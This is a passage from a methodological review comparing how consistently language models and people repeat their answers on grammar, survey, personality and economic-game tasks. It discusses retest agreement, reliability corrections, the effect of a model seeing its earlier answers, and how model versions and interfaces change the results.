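The larger gap in the open-length setting may also partly reflect coding errors. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people check how the original team had coded the models' 840 longer replies. In 29 percent of cases, at least 80 percent of the people who judged a reply disagreed with the original coding, mostly because they accepted a reply that the team had marked wrong. If coders misjudged one reply in ten at random, a model that gave the same answer every time would score only 73 percent for consistency on sets of three. Real coding errors are likely to repeat across similar replies, which would lower the score less, but the one-word figures are still safer to rely on.

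### Asking for a verdict and reading a probability

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote an earlier reply to the grammar study, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They argued that one can produce well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules, so a model may give a wrong verdict because it has trouble with the phrase "grammatically correct". They therefore measured the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assign to sentences instead of asking the models for verdicts.

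The method uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The key to the drawers is on the table" and the same sentence with "are". For each sentence, the researcher adds up the surprisal of its tokens, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower total. Both models scored at or near 100 percent on every feature except centre embedding, where clauses nest inside one another. People's own accuracy on that feature was only 47.1 percent.

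Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question using the exact instructions people had seen, with a choice between two letters. Davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 judged the sentences more accurately than people did. The bias toward yes disappeared in every model except davinci2.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged single sentences while the models now only had to rank pairs. They argued that if probabilities reflect grammaticality, a surprisal threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified only 60 percent of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted the response "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of "C".

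The threshold test is less damaging than it looks, because total surprisal grows with sentence length. Suppose each word adds 5 units and a grammatical error adds 6. A correct sentence of 8 words then totals 40, and the same sentence with an error totals 46. For a sentence of 20 words, the totals are 100 and 106. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet no single threshold separates the correct sentences from the faulty ones. But Leivada and colleagues are right that preferring one sentence to another is different from accepting or rejecting a sentence. The reply by Hu and colleagues also does not address the finding about stability, since it deals with accuracy and bias.

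For measuring consistency, the useful probabilities are those of the answers "yes" and "no" after the question, which are the model's answer distribution. Rakshit and colleagues took such a reading from Llama-2-70B, a model from Meta that had averaged 66 percent accuracy in the comprehension study. It gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item. That doesn't make it perfectly consistent, because a model can favour the right answer only slightly. If yes and no are the only possible answers and the temperature is 1, the gap between their log probabilities (natural logarithms) determines how often the model would agree with itself:

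| Gap between log probabilities | Probability of the favoured answer | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

If a researcher checks only which answer is more likely, all four rows count as fully accurate when the favoured answer is correct. The size of the gap between the answers' probabilities shows whether the preference is firm or close to a tie. Researchers can measure this gap without repeating the question, so memory can't affect the result. This method doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering.

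Researchers cannot read a person's probabilities directly, as they can a model's. Hu and colleagues compared the models' surprisals with the share of participants who accepted each sentence, and found a strong relationship (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67, as people tended to accept the less surprising sentences). But that share describes a group. In their data, 43 percent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work". This could mean that 43 percent of people always accept them, or that everyone accepts them 43 percent of the time, and only the second would be inconsistency. For sentences using "themselves" as a singular pronoun, the individual data show two groups, one that accepted nearly everything and one that followed the textbook rule. To learn one person's probabilities, a researcher has to repeat the question, and the person may remember their earlier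 answer.

### Newer models

The group that had reported the instability also reported the first signs of improvement. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) describes the same ten-repeat grammar test on ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bard. ChatGPT-4's odds of switching answers were about 60 percent lower than those of the other models. Its accuracy was 80.3 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for people, but people did better on ungrammatical sentences.

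*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) extends the comprehension test to several languages, again with three repeats for both people and models. Its stability score compares whether answers were right and counts "maybe" as wrong. A respondent who answers "no", "maybe" and "no" when the correct answer is "yes" would therefore count as perfectly stable.

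In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues gave the original English puzzles to two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, three times each and without earlier questions in the input. Both answered everything correctly, so neither changed an answer across the three runs. The researchers report a temperature of 0, but OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept that setting, so the company's own settings may have applied. The puzzles had also been public for some time, and GPT-5 may have been trained on them.

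For comparison, the same researchers tested 120 new people. Those who could see the puzzle and the question together were right 85.2 percent of the time, and those who saw the question only after the puzzle had gone were right 73.0 percent. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question twice, partly because they doubted that repeats would reveal much, so there is no human figure to compare with the two models' perfect stability.

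## A two-week human retest set against a rerun of simulations

Rakshit and colleagues had no human retest to compare with GPT-5's perfect stability. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) retested both people and a model in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They asked 1,052 American adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and had a language model answer as each of them. For 200 of these people, they ran the model again and counted how often it gave the same answer. The first version of the study, from 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the figures below come from a 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

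### One model answering as a thousand people

Each participant began with an interview of about two hours. The interviewer was an AI system with a synthetic voice. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States, and asked about topics such as childhood, work, health, debts, religion and politics. Participants then completed most of the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also took part in five short psychology experiments and played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much of $5 to give to another participant. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

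To simulate a participant, the researchers gave the model the interview transcript and asked it to predict how that person had answered, up to four questions at a time. They also tried simulations based only on a demographic description, only on the person's answers to other survey questions, or on the interview and those answers together. They excluded 27 GSS questions from the scoring because the interview included nearly the same questions, which left 150. Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they collected the data before that.

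For the 200 people whose simulations ran twice, Park and colleagues report these figures:

| Measure | People, two weeks apart | Interview simulations, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| GSS questions, same answer | 80% | 96% |
| GSS numerical questions, correlation across people | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Personality items, same answer | 58% | 92% |
| Personality trait scores, correlation across people | 0.88 | 0.98 |
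| Economic games, same choice | 53% | 89% |
| Economic games, correlation across people | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The simulations were more consistent than the people on every measure. Adding the survey answers to the model's input made little difference. Agreement was then 95 percent on the GSS and 87 percent in the games.

But the result depends heavily on the model. When the researchers reran the GPT-4o simulations for 100 participants, the two runs agreed on 79 percent of GSS questions, while the same participants agreed with themselves on 81 percent. The GPT-4o simulations were therefore slightly less consistent than people, while the Opus 5.5 simulations were much more consistent. The change of model may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt changed too. GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning about every answer option before choosing, which gave random sampling many chances to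 change the course of that reasoning. Opus 5.5 received a much shorter prompt. The researchers tried the longer prompt on Opus 5.5 and found that it didn't affect accuracy, but they don't report its effect on consistency.

### What changed between the repeats

The human retest reflected the usual changes in mood, attention and memory. The first time, participants also answered the questionnaire after a two-hour interview about their lives and politics, which could have influenced their answers. There was no interview before the retest.

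People were inconsistent even on questions that didn't ask for an opinion. On 35 GSS questions about facts and behaviour, such as work and family background, they gave the same answer 85 percent of the time. Few such facts change within two weeks, so most of the remaining 15 percent probably comes from slips, vague memories and answer categories that don't quite fit.

Overall, lasting changes of mind seem to explain little of the difference between people's first and second answers. The interview simulations matched 69.4 percent of people's first answers and 68.5 percent of their second. If many people had changed their minds for good after the interview, simulations based on it should have matched the second answers noticeably less often. This test is indirect, since people may have changed their minds on topics the interview didn't cover.

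Recall may matter more. Park and colleagues compare their retest with estimates that Hout and Hastings made from earlier GSS panels, in which interviewers questioned the same people three times, two years apart. Three waves make it possible to separate random error from lasting change. For the 131 questions that both studies cover, the average reliability was 0.73 in the panels, while the two-week correlation was 0.81. Real change would lower the two-week figure, so something else must have raised it. Park and colleagues suggest that people remembered some of their first answers, or that responding online rather than to an interviewer made their answers more consistent.

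If recall explained the whole difference, people would have repeated about 30 percent of their answers from memory, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.81. Without memory, agreement would then be about 71 percent instead of the 79.5 percent found for all participants. This estimate is rough because the two studies differed in their participants, period and method, and because the formula treats the correlations as if they came from ordinary numerical scores. Still, it shows that people may have remembered many of their answers after two weeks.

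Another selection effect may have raised the human figures. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people who completed the first wave and 72 percent as many who completed the second. Those who returned may well be more careful respondents than those who dropped out.

Almost none of this applied to the rerun. The model received the same transcript, questions and settings, so its answers could differ only because of random token sampling and the tiny numerical differences that server load can cause. It had no memory of its first run, but it could use the transcript as notes. In a check on 200 participants, the interview explicitly contained the answer to 10.5 percent of the GSS questions and contained or implied the answer to 41.4 percent. For those questions, the model could draw on the same passage in both runs.

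To match the human retest more closely, researchers could interview people again after two weeks and build a second simulation of each person from the new transcript. People would mention other events from their lives and perhaps describe their politics in other words. Agreement between the two simulations would probably fall below 96 percent, but nobody knows how far, because the participants gave only one interview.

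The people and the model also had different tasks. A participant reports an opinion, while the model predicts which answer the participant gave. A model with the correct answer distribution for Mr. Brown would be right most often if it predicted yes every time. Its two runs would then always agree, although his own answers match in only 68 percent of pairs. So a gap such as 96 against 80 percent would appear even if the model estimated perfectly how undecided each person was.

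In the games, Opus 5.5's tendency to make the same middling choice for most people probably adds to the gap, because the model will also repeat that choice when the simulation of a person is rerun. In the trust game, a player gives money to a partner who may return some of it. With no information about a person, Opus 5.5 sent half of its money. When given an interview, it sent 51 percent on average, while the participants sent 68 percent.

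### Two correlations for the same games

The study gives a correlation of 0.44 for people in the economic games, but it also reports their retest correlation as 0.90. The two figures differ mainly because the researchers correlated different things.

The figure of 0.44 is an average of ordinary retest correlations, each of which compares people within one game. Park and colleagues calculated one for each of the five games. The correlations ranged from 0.31 in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, to 0.50 for the amount sent in the trust game.

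The figure of 0.90 is a correlation across games within one person. It is high if a person gives the most in the same games both times. Suppose Ann gives 40, 60 and 80 percent of her money in three games, and 50, 70 and 90 percent two weeks later. Ben gives 50, 70 and 90 percent the first time and 40, 60 and 80 percent the second. Each person's correlation across the games is perfect. But in every game Ben gives more than Ann the first time and less the second time, so the correlation across the two people is −1.

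The within-person figure is high partly because nearly everyone chooses larger amounts in some games than in others. It would stay high even if no one were consistently more generous than anyone else.

The way the researchers averaged it also raises the figure. They first converted each person's correlation r with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then averaged the z values and converted the result back. This is a standard procedure, but z is infinite when r is exactly 1, so they replaced 1 with 0.999999, which gives a z of 7.25. For comparison, a correlation of 0.9 gives 1.47. According to a footnote, about 12 percent of participants gave identical answers in both waves of certain games. If all of these people entered the average at 7.25, the other 88 percent would need an average correlation of only about 0.59 to produce the overall 0.90. Replacing 1 with 0.99 would give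 about 0.73 from the same answers.

The same experiment can therefore look like a near tie or a wide gap:

| Statistic for the games | People, two weeks apart | Interview simulations, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice | 53% | 89% |
| Correlation across people, within a game | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Correlation across games, within a person | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. Simulations that saw only demographics predicted people's choices better than those that saw the interview when measured by correlations within a person (0.56 versus 0.48), but worse when measured by correlations across people (0.04 versus 0.11), though both of the latter figures are very low.

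The same thing happens to a lesser degree with the personality questionnaire. On the retest, people chose the same point on the five-point scale only 58 percent of the time, yet their trait scores correlated at 0.88, partly because each score averages several items.

### Dividing accuracy by people's own agreement

Park and colleagues retested people mainly to find out how accurate they could expect a simulation to be. If someone answers differently two weeks later, it seems unreasonable to blame a model for missing the first answer. The 2024 version therefore divided the simulations' accuracy by people's agreement with themselves and reported 85 percent for the GSS. A score of 100 percent would mean that a simulation matched people's first answers as often as their own second answers did.

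Without the 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, the GPT-4o figure is 83 percent. The 2026 version no longer leads with this ratio and reports the two rates side by side. The best simulations under ordinary prompting, which saw both the interview and the survey answers, were right 72.8 percent of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

That is an improvement, because the ratio makes weak predictions look strong. Someone who knew nothing about a participant and always guessed the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3 percent of the time. Dividing that by 79.5 percent, the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers, gives a ratio of 75 percent. The gap between the two rates is about 20 points. The GPT-4o interview simulations were 65.6 percent accurate, which gives a ratio of 83 percent but covers only 31 percent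 of the gap. The best Opus 5.5 simulations covered about two-thirds of it.

People's agreement with their own earlier answers still helps show where to expect errors. The researchers sorted questions into three groups by how stable Hout and Hastings had found people's views to be over two years. People's two-week agreement was 74.6 percent for the least stable group, 77.4 percent for the middle one and 81.7 percent for the most stable. The simulations were right 68.8, 67.5 and 74.7 percent of the time, also doing best on the most stable questions. People with little education or very low incomes changed their answers more than others, and the simulations predicted their answers less accurately. A model's apparent bias against a group may partly reflect that group's less consistent answers.

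### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A simulation's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement, so the gap between 72.8 and 79.5 percent doesn't show how far the simulations are from the best possible result. Retest agreement compares two answers that both contain some randomness, while accuracy compares one such answer with a prediction that need not contain any. For Mr. Brown, predicting yes every time is right in 80 percent of cases, well above his agreement with himself.

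Suppose that every GSS question had two options, that every person were equally unstable on all of them, and that each answer were an independent draw. If p is the probability of the answer a person favours, then their pairwise agreement is

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.795

Solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2 × 0.795 − 1)) = 0.884

A predictor that always gave each person's favoured answer would therefore be right 88.4 percent of the time. The best simulations would be nearly 16 points short of that, more than twice the apparent gap.

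Something similar holds for any number of options. If p_max is the probability of the favoured answer, then

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ² ≤ p_max × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) = p_max

because no probability is larger than p_max and they add up to 1. Without memory or change between the waves, the best possible accuracy is therefore at least as high as retest agreement. It also can't exceed the square root of that agreement, because p_max² is one of the terms in the sum. For agreement of 79.5 percent, the limit is 89.2 percent.

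Some of the study's results exceed the supposed ceiling. The GPT-4o simulations matched 83 percent of people's first answers about whether they had a supervisor at work. The study gives a ratio of 1.05 for this question, which means people matched their own first answers only about 79 percent of the time. One participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years. A model that reads this in an interview can infer that the person has no supervisor, but the participant may still press the wrong button on one of the two occasions.

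The highest possible accuracy depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across the questions. If people always gave the same answer to 59 percent of the questions and tossed a coin for the other 41 percent, they would again agree with themselves 79.5 percent of the time. Nobody can predict a coin toss, so the best possible accuracy would also be 79.5 percent.

Memory can push the ceiling below retest agreement. When Mr. Brown repeated half of his answers from memory, his agreement rose to 84 percent, but predicting his first answer remained as hard as before, so the best possible accuracy was still 80 percent. The following cases all produce the observed agreement of 79.5 percent on yes/no questions:

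| Answers repeated from memory | How unstable the answers are without memory | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All equally unstable | 88.4% |
| None | 59% fixed, 41% coin tosses | 79.5% |
| 30% | All equally unstable | 82.2% |
| 30% | 41% fixed, 59% coin tosses | 70.7% |

The last case is extreme, and the simulations' accuracy of 72.8 percent suggests that the real ceiling is higher. Two answers per person to each question aren't enough to distinguish the other cases. Estimating how unstable a person is on a particular question would require many more repeats, as in Tversky's experiment with gambles, but memory would then be a problem again.

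The real GSS questions also differ in their number of options. People agreed with themselves on 88.4 percent of the 52 yes/no questions, 86.0 percent of the 18 questions with unordered categories and 72.3 percent of the 80 questions with ordered scales. The 88.4 percent is measured agreement and matches the calculated ceiling above only by coincidence. If people were equally unstable on all the yes/no questions and didn't remember their earlier answers, the best possible accuracy for a simulation on those questions would be 93.8 percent. The best simulations reached 83.8 percent.

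### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Test theory has an older way of allowing for inconsistent answers. Random errors weaken the correlation between two measures, because part of each score has nothing to do with the other. Charles Spearman's correction, which *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* dates to papers of 1904 and 1910, estimates what the correlation would be without these errors:

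corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two measures correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. *Modifying Spearman’s Attenuation Equation to Yield Partial Corrections for Measurement Error* (Nicewander, 2017) explains that the full correction amounts to raising both reliabilities to 1.0.

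Park and colleagues applied the correction to the simulations that saw both the interview and the survey answers. On GSS questions with ordered scales, the simulated answers correlated at 0.64 with people's real ones. This is a polychoric correlation, which estimates how closely the underlying attitudes are related when the answer scale has only a few steps. The retest correlation was 0.76 for people and about 0.98 for the simulations, so the corrected value is 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74.

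The two reliabilities in this formula measure different things. In the human figure, everything that changed over two weeks counts as error, including mood, misreadings and real changes of opinion, though participants' recall of their earlier answers raises the figure. In the model's figure, only sampling randomness counts as error. If a participant had just lost a job and sounded much gloomier than usual in the interview, the model would read the same gloomy transcript in both runs, so the rerun wouldn't reveal that the mood was unusual.

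Johnson (1950) raised a related objection to some of the reliability coefficients that psychologists put into the formula. When two forms of a test contain different questions, they correlate less well with each other, and the reliability coefficient includes this as error. According to Johnson, the difference between the forms doesn't lower the test's correlation with other measures, so the formula corrects for a loss that never happened and gives too high a result.

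Real changes of mind between the two waves cause the same problem here. They lower people's retest correlation, but not the correlation between the simulations and people's first answers, because people gave those answers in the same wave as the interview. To the extent that people changed their minds, 0.74 is too high. People's memory of their first answers has the opposite effect, because it raises the retest correlation and makes the correction too small.

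Different assumptions about the reliabilities give the following results for the observed correlation of 0.64. Only the first row uses the study's own figures:

| Assumption | Reliability of people | Reliability of simulations | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week retest and immediate rerun | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Real change lowered the retest by 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Recall raised the retest by 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
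| Simulations from a second interview correlate at 0.80 with the first | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The 0.08 in the third row is the average gap between the two-week correlations and the reliabilities from Hout and Hastings, while the 0.04 and the 0.80 for a second interview are invented. The second interview makes the most difference, but the study has no data on it.

The correction also favours inconsistent models. Opus 5.5 predicted GSS answers more accurately than GPT-4o for every type of simulation, by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points. But GPT-4o's answers varied more between runs, so its correlations were corrected upwards by more, and Park and colleagues found the two models indistinguishable on the GSS after correcting both. The correction makes sense for estimating how well the average of very many GPT-4o runs would track people's stable views. But the corrected correlation doesn't describe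 a single run, which is what the accuracy figures measure and what a researcher gets by asking each simulated person once.

Nicewander's partial corrections offer a compromise, because they raise a reliability to a chosen level below 1.0. For example, a researcher could correct people's answers to the simulations' reliability of 0.98 and leave the simulations' randomness uncorrected. The correlation of 0.64 would then become 0.64 × √(0.98 / 0.76) = 0.73. This hardly differs from the full correction for a model as consistent as Opus 5.5, but GPT-4o's inconsistency would still lower its correlation.

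## Personality questionnaires given to models with and without their earlier answers

In the two-week retest, people could remember some of their first answers, while the rerun model had no record of its own. Researchers can't remove a person's memory, but they can give a model something like a memory by leaving its earlier questions and answers in its input. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with a personality questionnaire and found that most models became more consistent. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) report that leaving in the earlier answers can also make models less consistent.

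### Remembering the questionnaire or the previous session

The questionnaire in CAPE has 120 statements, and the model rates how well each one describes it on a five-point scale from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". In one condition, the researchers reset the model before every statement. In the other, the model rates all 120 in one conversation, so its input for the last statement contains the 119 earlier statements and its ratings of them.

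The condition with resets is like Mr. Brown, who forgets everything between questions. The condition with history is closer to a person who fills in a questionnaire and may try to give a coherent picture of themselves. In the study's illustration, a model without history rates both "You take charge" and "You wait for others to lead the way" as very accurate. When its first answer stays in the input, it rates the second statement as very inaccurate.

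Neither condition reproduces a human retest. Even when the model can see its earlier answers within a run, it begins each new run through the questionnaire with an empty conversation. To imitate a human retest, researchers would have to put the model's first set of answers into its input before the second run, perhaps with some deleted to imitate forgetting, but neither study did this.

### Three runs in a fixed order

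Sandhan and colleagues tested seven models, always with the statements in the same order. They varied the temperature, the wording of the answer options, the order of the options, the instruction, and the wording of the statements, with three versions of each and one run per version. They also ran each model three times with identical input. The temperature was 0 except where they varied it.

The study's simplest measure is the percentage of statements that receive the same score in all three runs. Random guessing would give 4 percent. The last two columns below show the study's figures averaged over the five kinds of change.

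| Model | Identical runs, reset | Identical runs, history | Changed runs, reset | Changed runs, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87% | 92% | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 93% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100% | 100% | 58% | 68% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 100% | 100% | 35% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 36% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 100% | 46% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 93% | 96% | 52% | 54% |

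History raised agreement in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and change, lowered it in eight and left one the same. Some of the effects were very large. When the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 12 percent of statements without history and 70 percent with it. But when they reworded the instruction, history lowered GPT-4-Turbo's agreement from 53 to 33 percent. Each change had only three versions, so a different set of rewordings could have given quite different figures.

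As in the comprehension study, agreement across three runs is a stricter measure than pairwise agreement. With five options, three answers that don't all match may include one matching pair or none, so 70 percent agreement across three runs means 70 to 80 percent pairwise agreement.

### How earlier answers affect later ones

Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gain in consistency to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input. They tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo by including only the most recent questions and answers in the input. The more they included, the closer the model's answers came to those it gave with the full history.

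The researchers also changed every earlier answer in the input to C, the neutral option, which the models normally chose only two or three times in 120 statements. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C for 30 to 35 statements, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. A model can therefore be consistent because it copies its earlier answers, regardless of the new question.

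Giving the models their earlier answers also changed the personality they described. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo shifted the most, even though both models became more consistent between identical runs. So if a model is more consistent when given its earlier answers, that doesn't mean it has become better at reporting the answers it would give without them.

### The same statements in 250 orders

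Tosato and colleagues tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (also called weights). They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which covers traits such as extraversion, and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. In the main experiment, each model rated the statements in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers in the input. Another experiment used 100 rewordings. Both experiments used a temperature of 0.

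The first version of the study reports that reordering alone shifted scores by about 20 percent of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the abstract this figure is an average, but in the conclusion variability "reaches" 20 percent, so it's unclear how typical such a shift is. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4.

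A standard deviation doesn't directly show how often a model repeats its answer, but it does set a limit. The average squared difference between two independent ratings is twice the variance, which here is

2 × 0.4² = 0.32

If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs, the mean squared difference between pairs of ratings is twice the variance, or 0.32. Different whole-number ratings are at least 1 apart, so at most 32 percent of pairs can differ and at least 68 percent must agree. Agreement is exactly 68 percent if the model answers 4 in 80 percent of runs and 5 in the rest. If it answers 5 in 99 percent of runs and 1 in the rest, the standard deviation is still about 0.4, but agreement is 98 percent.

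Tosato and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, have relatively stable views of themselves, but they didn't retest any people. In the two-week human retest, participants repeated their answer on 58 percent of personality items. Since 42 percent of the pairs of answers differed, the average variance must have been at least 0.21, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.46. By that standard, a model with a standard deviation slightly above 0.4 isn't unusually inconsistent. The comparison is rough, because the people answered again after two weeks, while the models were given the questions in a new order.

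The models' inconsistency doesn't seem to come only from being asked about human experiences. When the researchers rewrote the statements to suit a language model, replacing "Is talkative", for example, with "I generate lengthy, detailed responses", the ratings varied more than they had with the original statements.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Tosato and colleagues gave reworded statements to 23 models, with and without their earlier answers. With earlier answers, the responses of the 19 models below 50 billion parameters became much more variable, while those of the four larger models became more consistent. CAPE shows a similar pattern for reworded statements in its three Llama models. With earlier answers, agreement fell from 55 to 51 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, but rose from 47 to 73 percent for the 70-billion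 model and from 54 to 63 percent for the 405-billion model. Both studies suggest that including earlier answers improves consistency more in large models than in small ones.

Tosato and colleagues report a very small p-value for large models, based on 284 differences in variability. These differences come from 71 statements given to each of four models, and differences from the same model are probably related. The result is therefore strong evidence about those four models but much weaker evidence about large models in general.

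The order of the questions also affects the answers. A model that is reset before every question never sees the other questions, so their order can't affect it. The 20 percent shift is therefore an effect of the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

If a model copies its earlier answers, its measured consistency depends on whether the order of the statements is fixed or random. In an extreme case, a model at temperature 0 agrees with 80 of 100 statements and disagrees with 20 when it sees each one alone, but repeats its first answer throughout when it can see its earlier answers. If the order is fixed, the first answer is always the same, so all runs are identical. If the order is random, the first answer is "agree" in 80 percent of runs and "disagree" in 20 percent, so pairwise agreement between runs falls to 68 percent.

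Sandhan and colleagues found signs of this when they compared three orders of the statements. The profiles of the two GPT models hardly changed, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed a lot, especially when all the statements about one trait were grouped together. These were also the two models that copied the forged answers completely. People seem to resemble the GPT models, since Schell and Oswald found in 2013 that item order made little difference to human personality scores.

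The choice of measure can also reverse the result. When Sandhan and colleagues reworded the answer options, showing Llama-3.1-405B its earlier answers lowered the share of statements it answered identically in all three runs from 62 to 37 percent. But the average distance between two runs also fell, from 0.52 to 0.44 points, which indicates greater consistency. The model changed its answers more often but by less. When it saw its earlier answers, the average distance on statements where the runs disagreed was about 0.69 points. The smallest possible value is 0.67, when one run differs from the other two by a single point, so nearly all the disagreements were that small.

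CAPE's own measure, trajectory consistency, compares the pattern of scores over the whole questionnaire. It averages neighbouring answers, puts each run on a common scale and measures how much the resulting curves overlap. Like a correlation, it doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount. When the researchers reworded the statements for Claude-3.5-Haiku, showing the model its earlier answers raised exact agreement from 28 to 65 percent, but trajectory consistency barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.2 percent.

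### One model through two interfaces

Even without any history, two tests of a model may not reach the same respondent. Many models are available both through a programming interface and through a chat website, and the two can give very different figures for consistency. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, asked GPT models to rate 687 Italian and English metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", for qualities such as how familiar they are. They collected every rating in two independent sessions. These are the correlations between the sessions for GPT-4o-mini, the one model they used both ways:

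| Rating | Language | Programming interface | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | English | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Familiarity | Italian | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Ease of picturing | English | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Ease of picturing | Italian | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility | English | 0.99 | 0.91 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only through the programming interface, scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

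The two routes also used different kinds of ratings. Through the programming interface, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-Turbo assigned a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1, which gives a weighted average of 2.158. This is close to what Lord and Novick would call the model's true score. The website returns a single written rating and doesn't let the user set the temperature.

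A nearly perfect correlation between weighted averages doesn't mean that the model would repeat individual ratings. If it drew its rating from those three probabilities, its pairwise agreement on "Evolution is a lottery" would be only

0.768² + 0.195² + 0.037² = 0.63

Random draws like these could explain the whole gap between the two routes. The variance of a single draw in this example is about 0.21. If every metaphor had this variance and the true scores varied across metaphors with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, two sets of single ratings would correlate at 0.67, even though the model hadn't changed. The correlation would be 0.83 with a standard deviation of 1 point and 0.92 with 1.5 points. These values happen to span almost the same range as the website's figures. The website's figures could therefore arise without other causes, such as hidden instructions on the website, though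 the calculation doesn't rule them out.

Familiarity ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave through the API predicted how quickly people judged whether a metaphor made sense, but its ratings from the website didn't.

### A different model under the same name

A company can also replace or alter a model without changing the name researchers use to request it. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had models play a game in which a player can give up one credit so that a partner receives three. Each request covered one decision and included nothing from earlier ones. When the model knew nothing about its partner, its rate of giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name.

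If each rate came from 24 decisions, the study's usual number, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. Wu and Xiao list their main model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July, but they don't say which runs produced the two rates. The shift may therefore reflect the switch between models or a change within one of them.

Such a shift can look like inconsistency. At a giving rate of 0.6, pairwise agreement is 0.52, and at 0.93 it is 0.87. If a researcher takes one answer from before the shift and one from after it, they match with probability

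0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.59

A researcher who ran both the test and the retest after the shift would call the model fairly consistent. If the test came before the shift and the retest after it, the researcher would call the same model name inconsistent. This second result resembles a human retest in which some people have really changed their minds.

Comparisons between conditions were more reliable than the rates themselves. In repeated tests, the main model gave less often after a report that its current partner had kept their credit, but not after a report about someone else. However, one version of the model reacted strongly to reports that included a percentage, while another did not. Wu and Xiao therefore include the model's identity and the date with every rate they report. Researchers can avoid unannounced changes to a model by running an open one on their own computers, as Tosato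 and colleagues did, because the weights then stay the same.

Even with fixed weights, a model may not act as the same respondent each time. Wu and Xiao ran one DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode off and on. When told that its partner had kept their credit, the model chose to give every time with reasoning off (24 decisions) and never with it on, so its answers were consistent within each mode but never matched across modes.

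### Variation at temperature 0

A model's answers can vary even when its name, settings and input stay the same. In CAPE's three identical runs without earlier answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gave differing answers to 13 and 16 percent of the statements, respectively, although the temperature was 0. The likely cause is the rounding effect that Thinking Machines described in 2025, in which a busy server adds the same numbers in a different order and gets a slightly different result.

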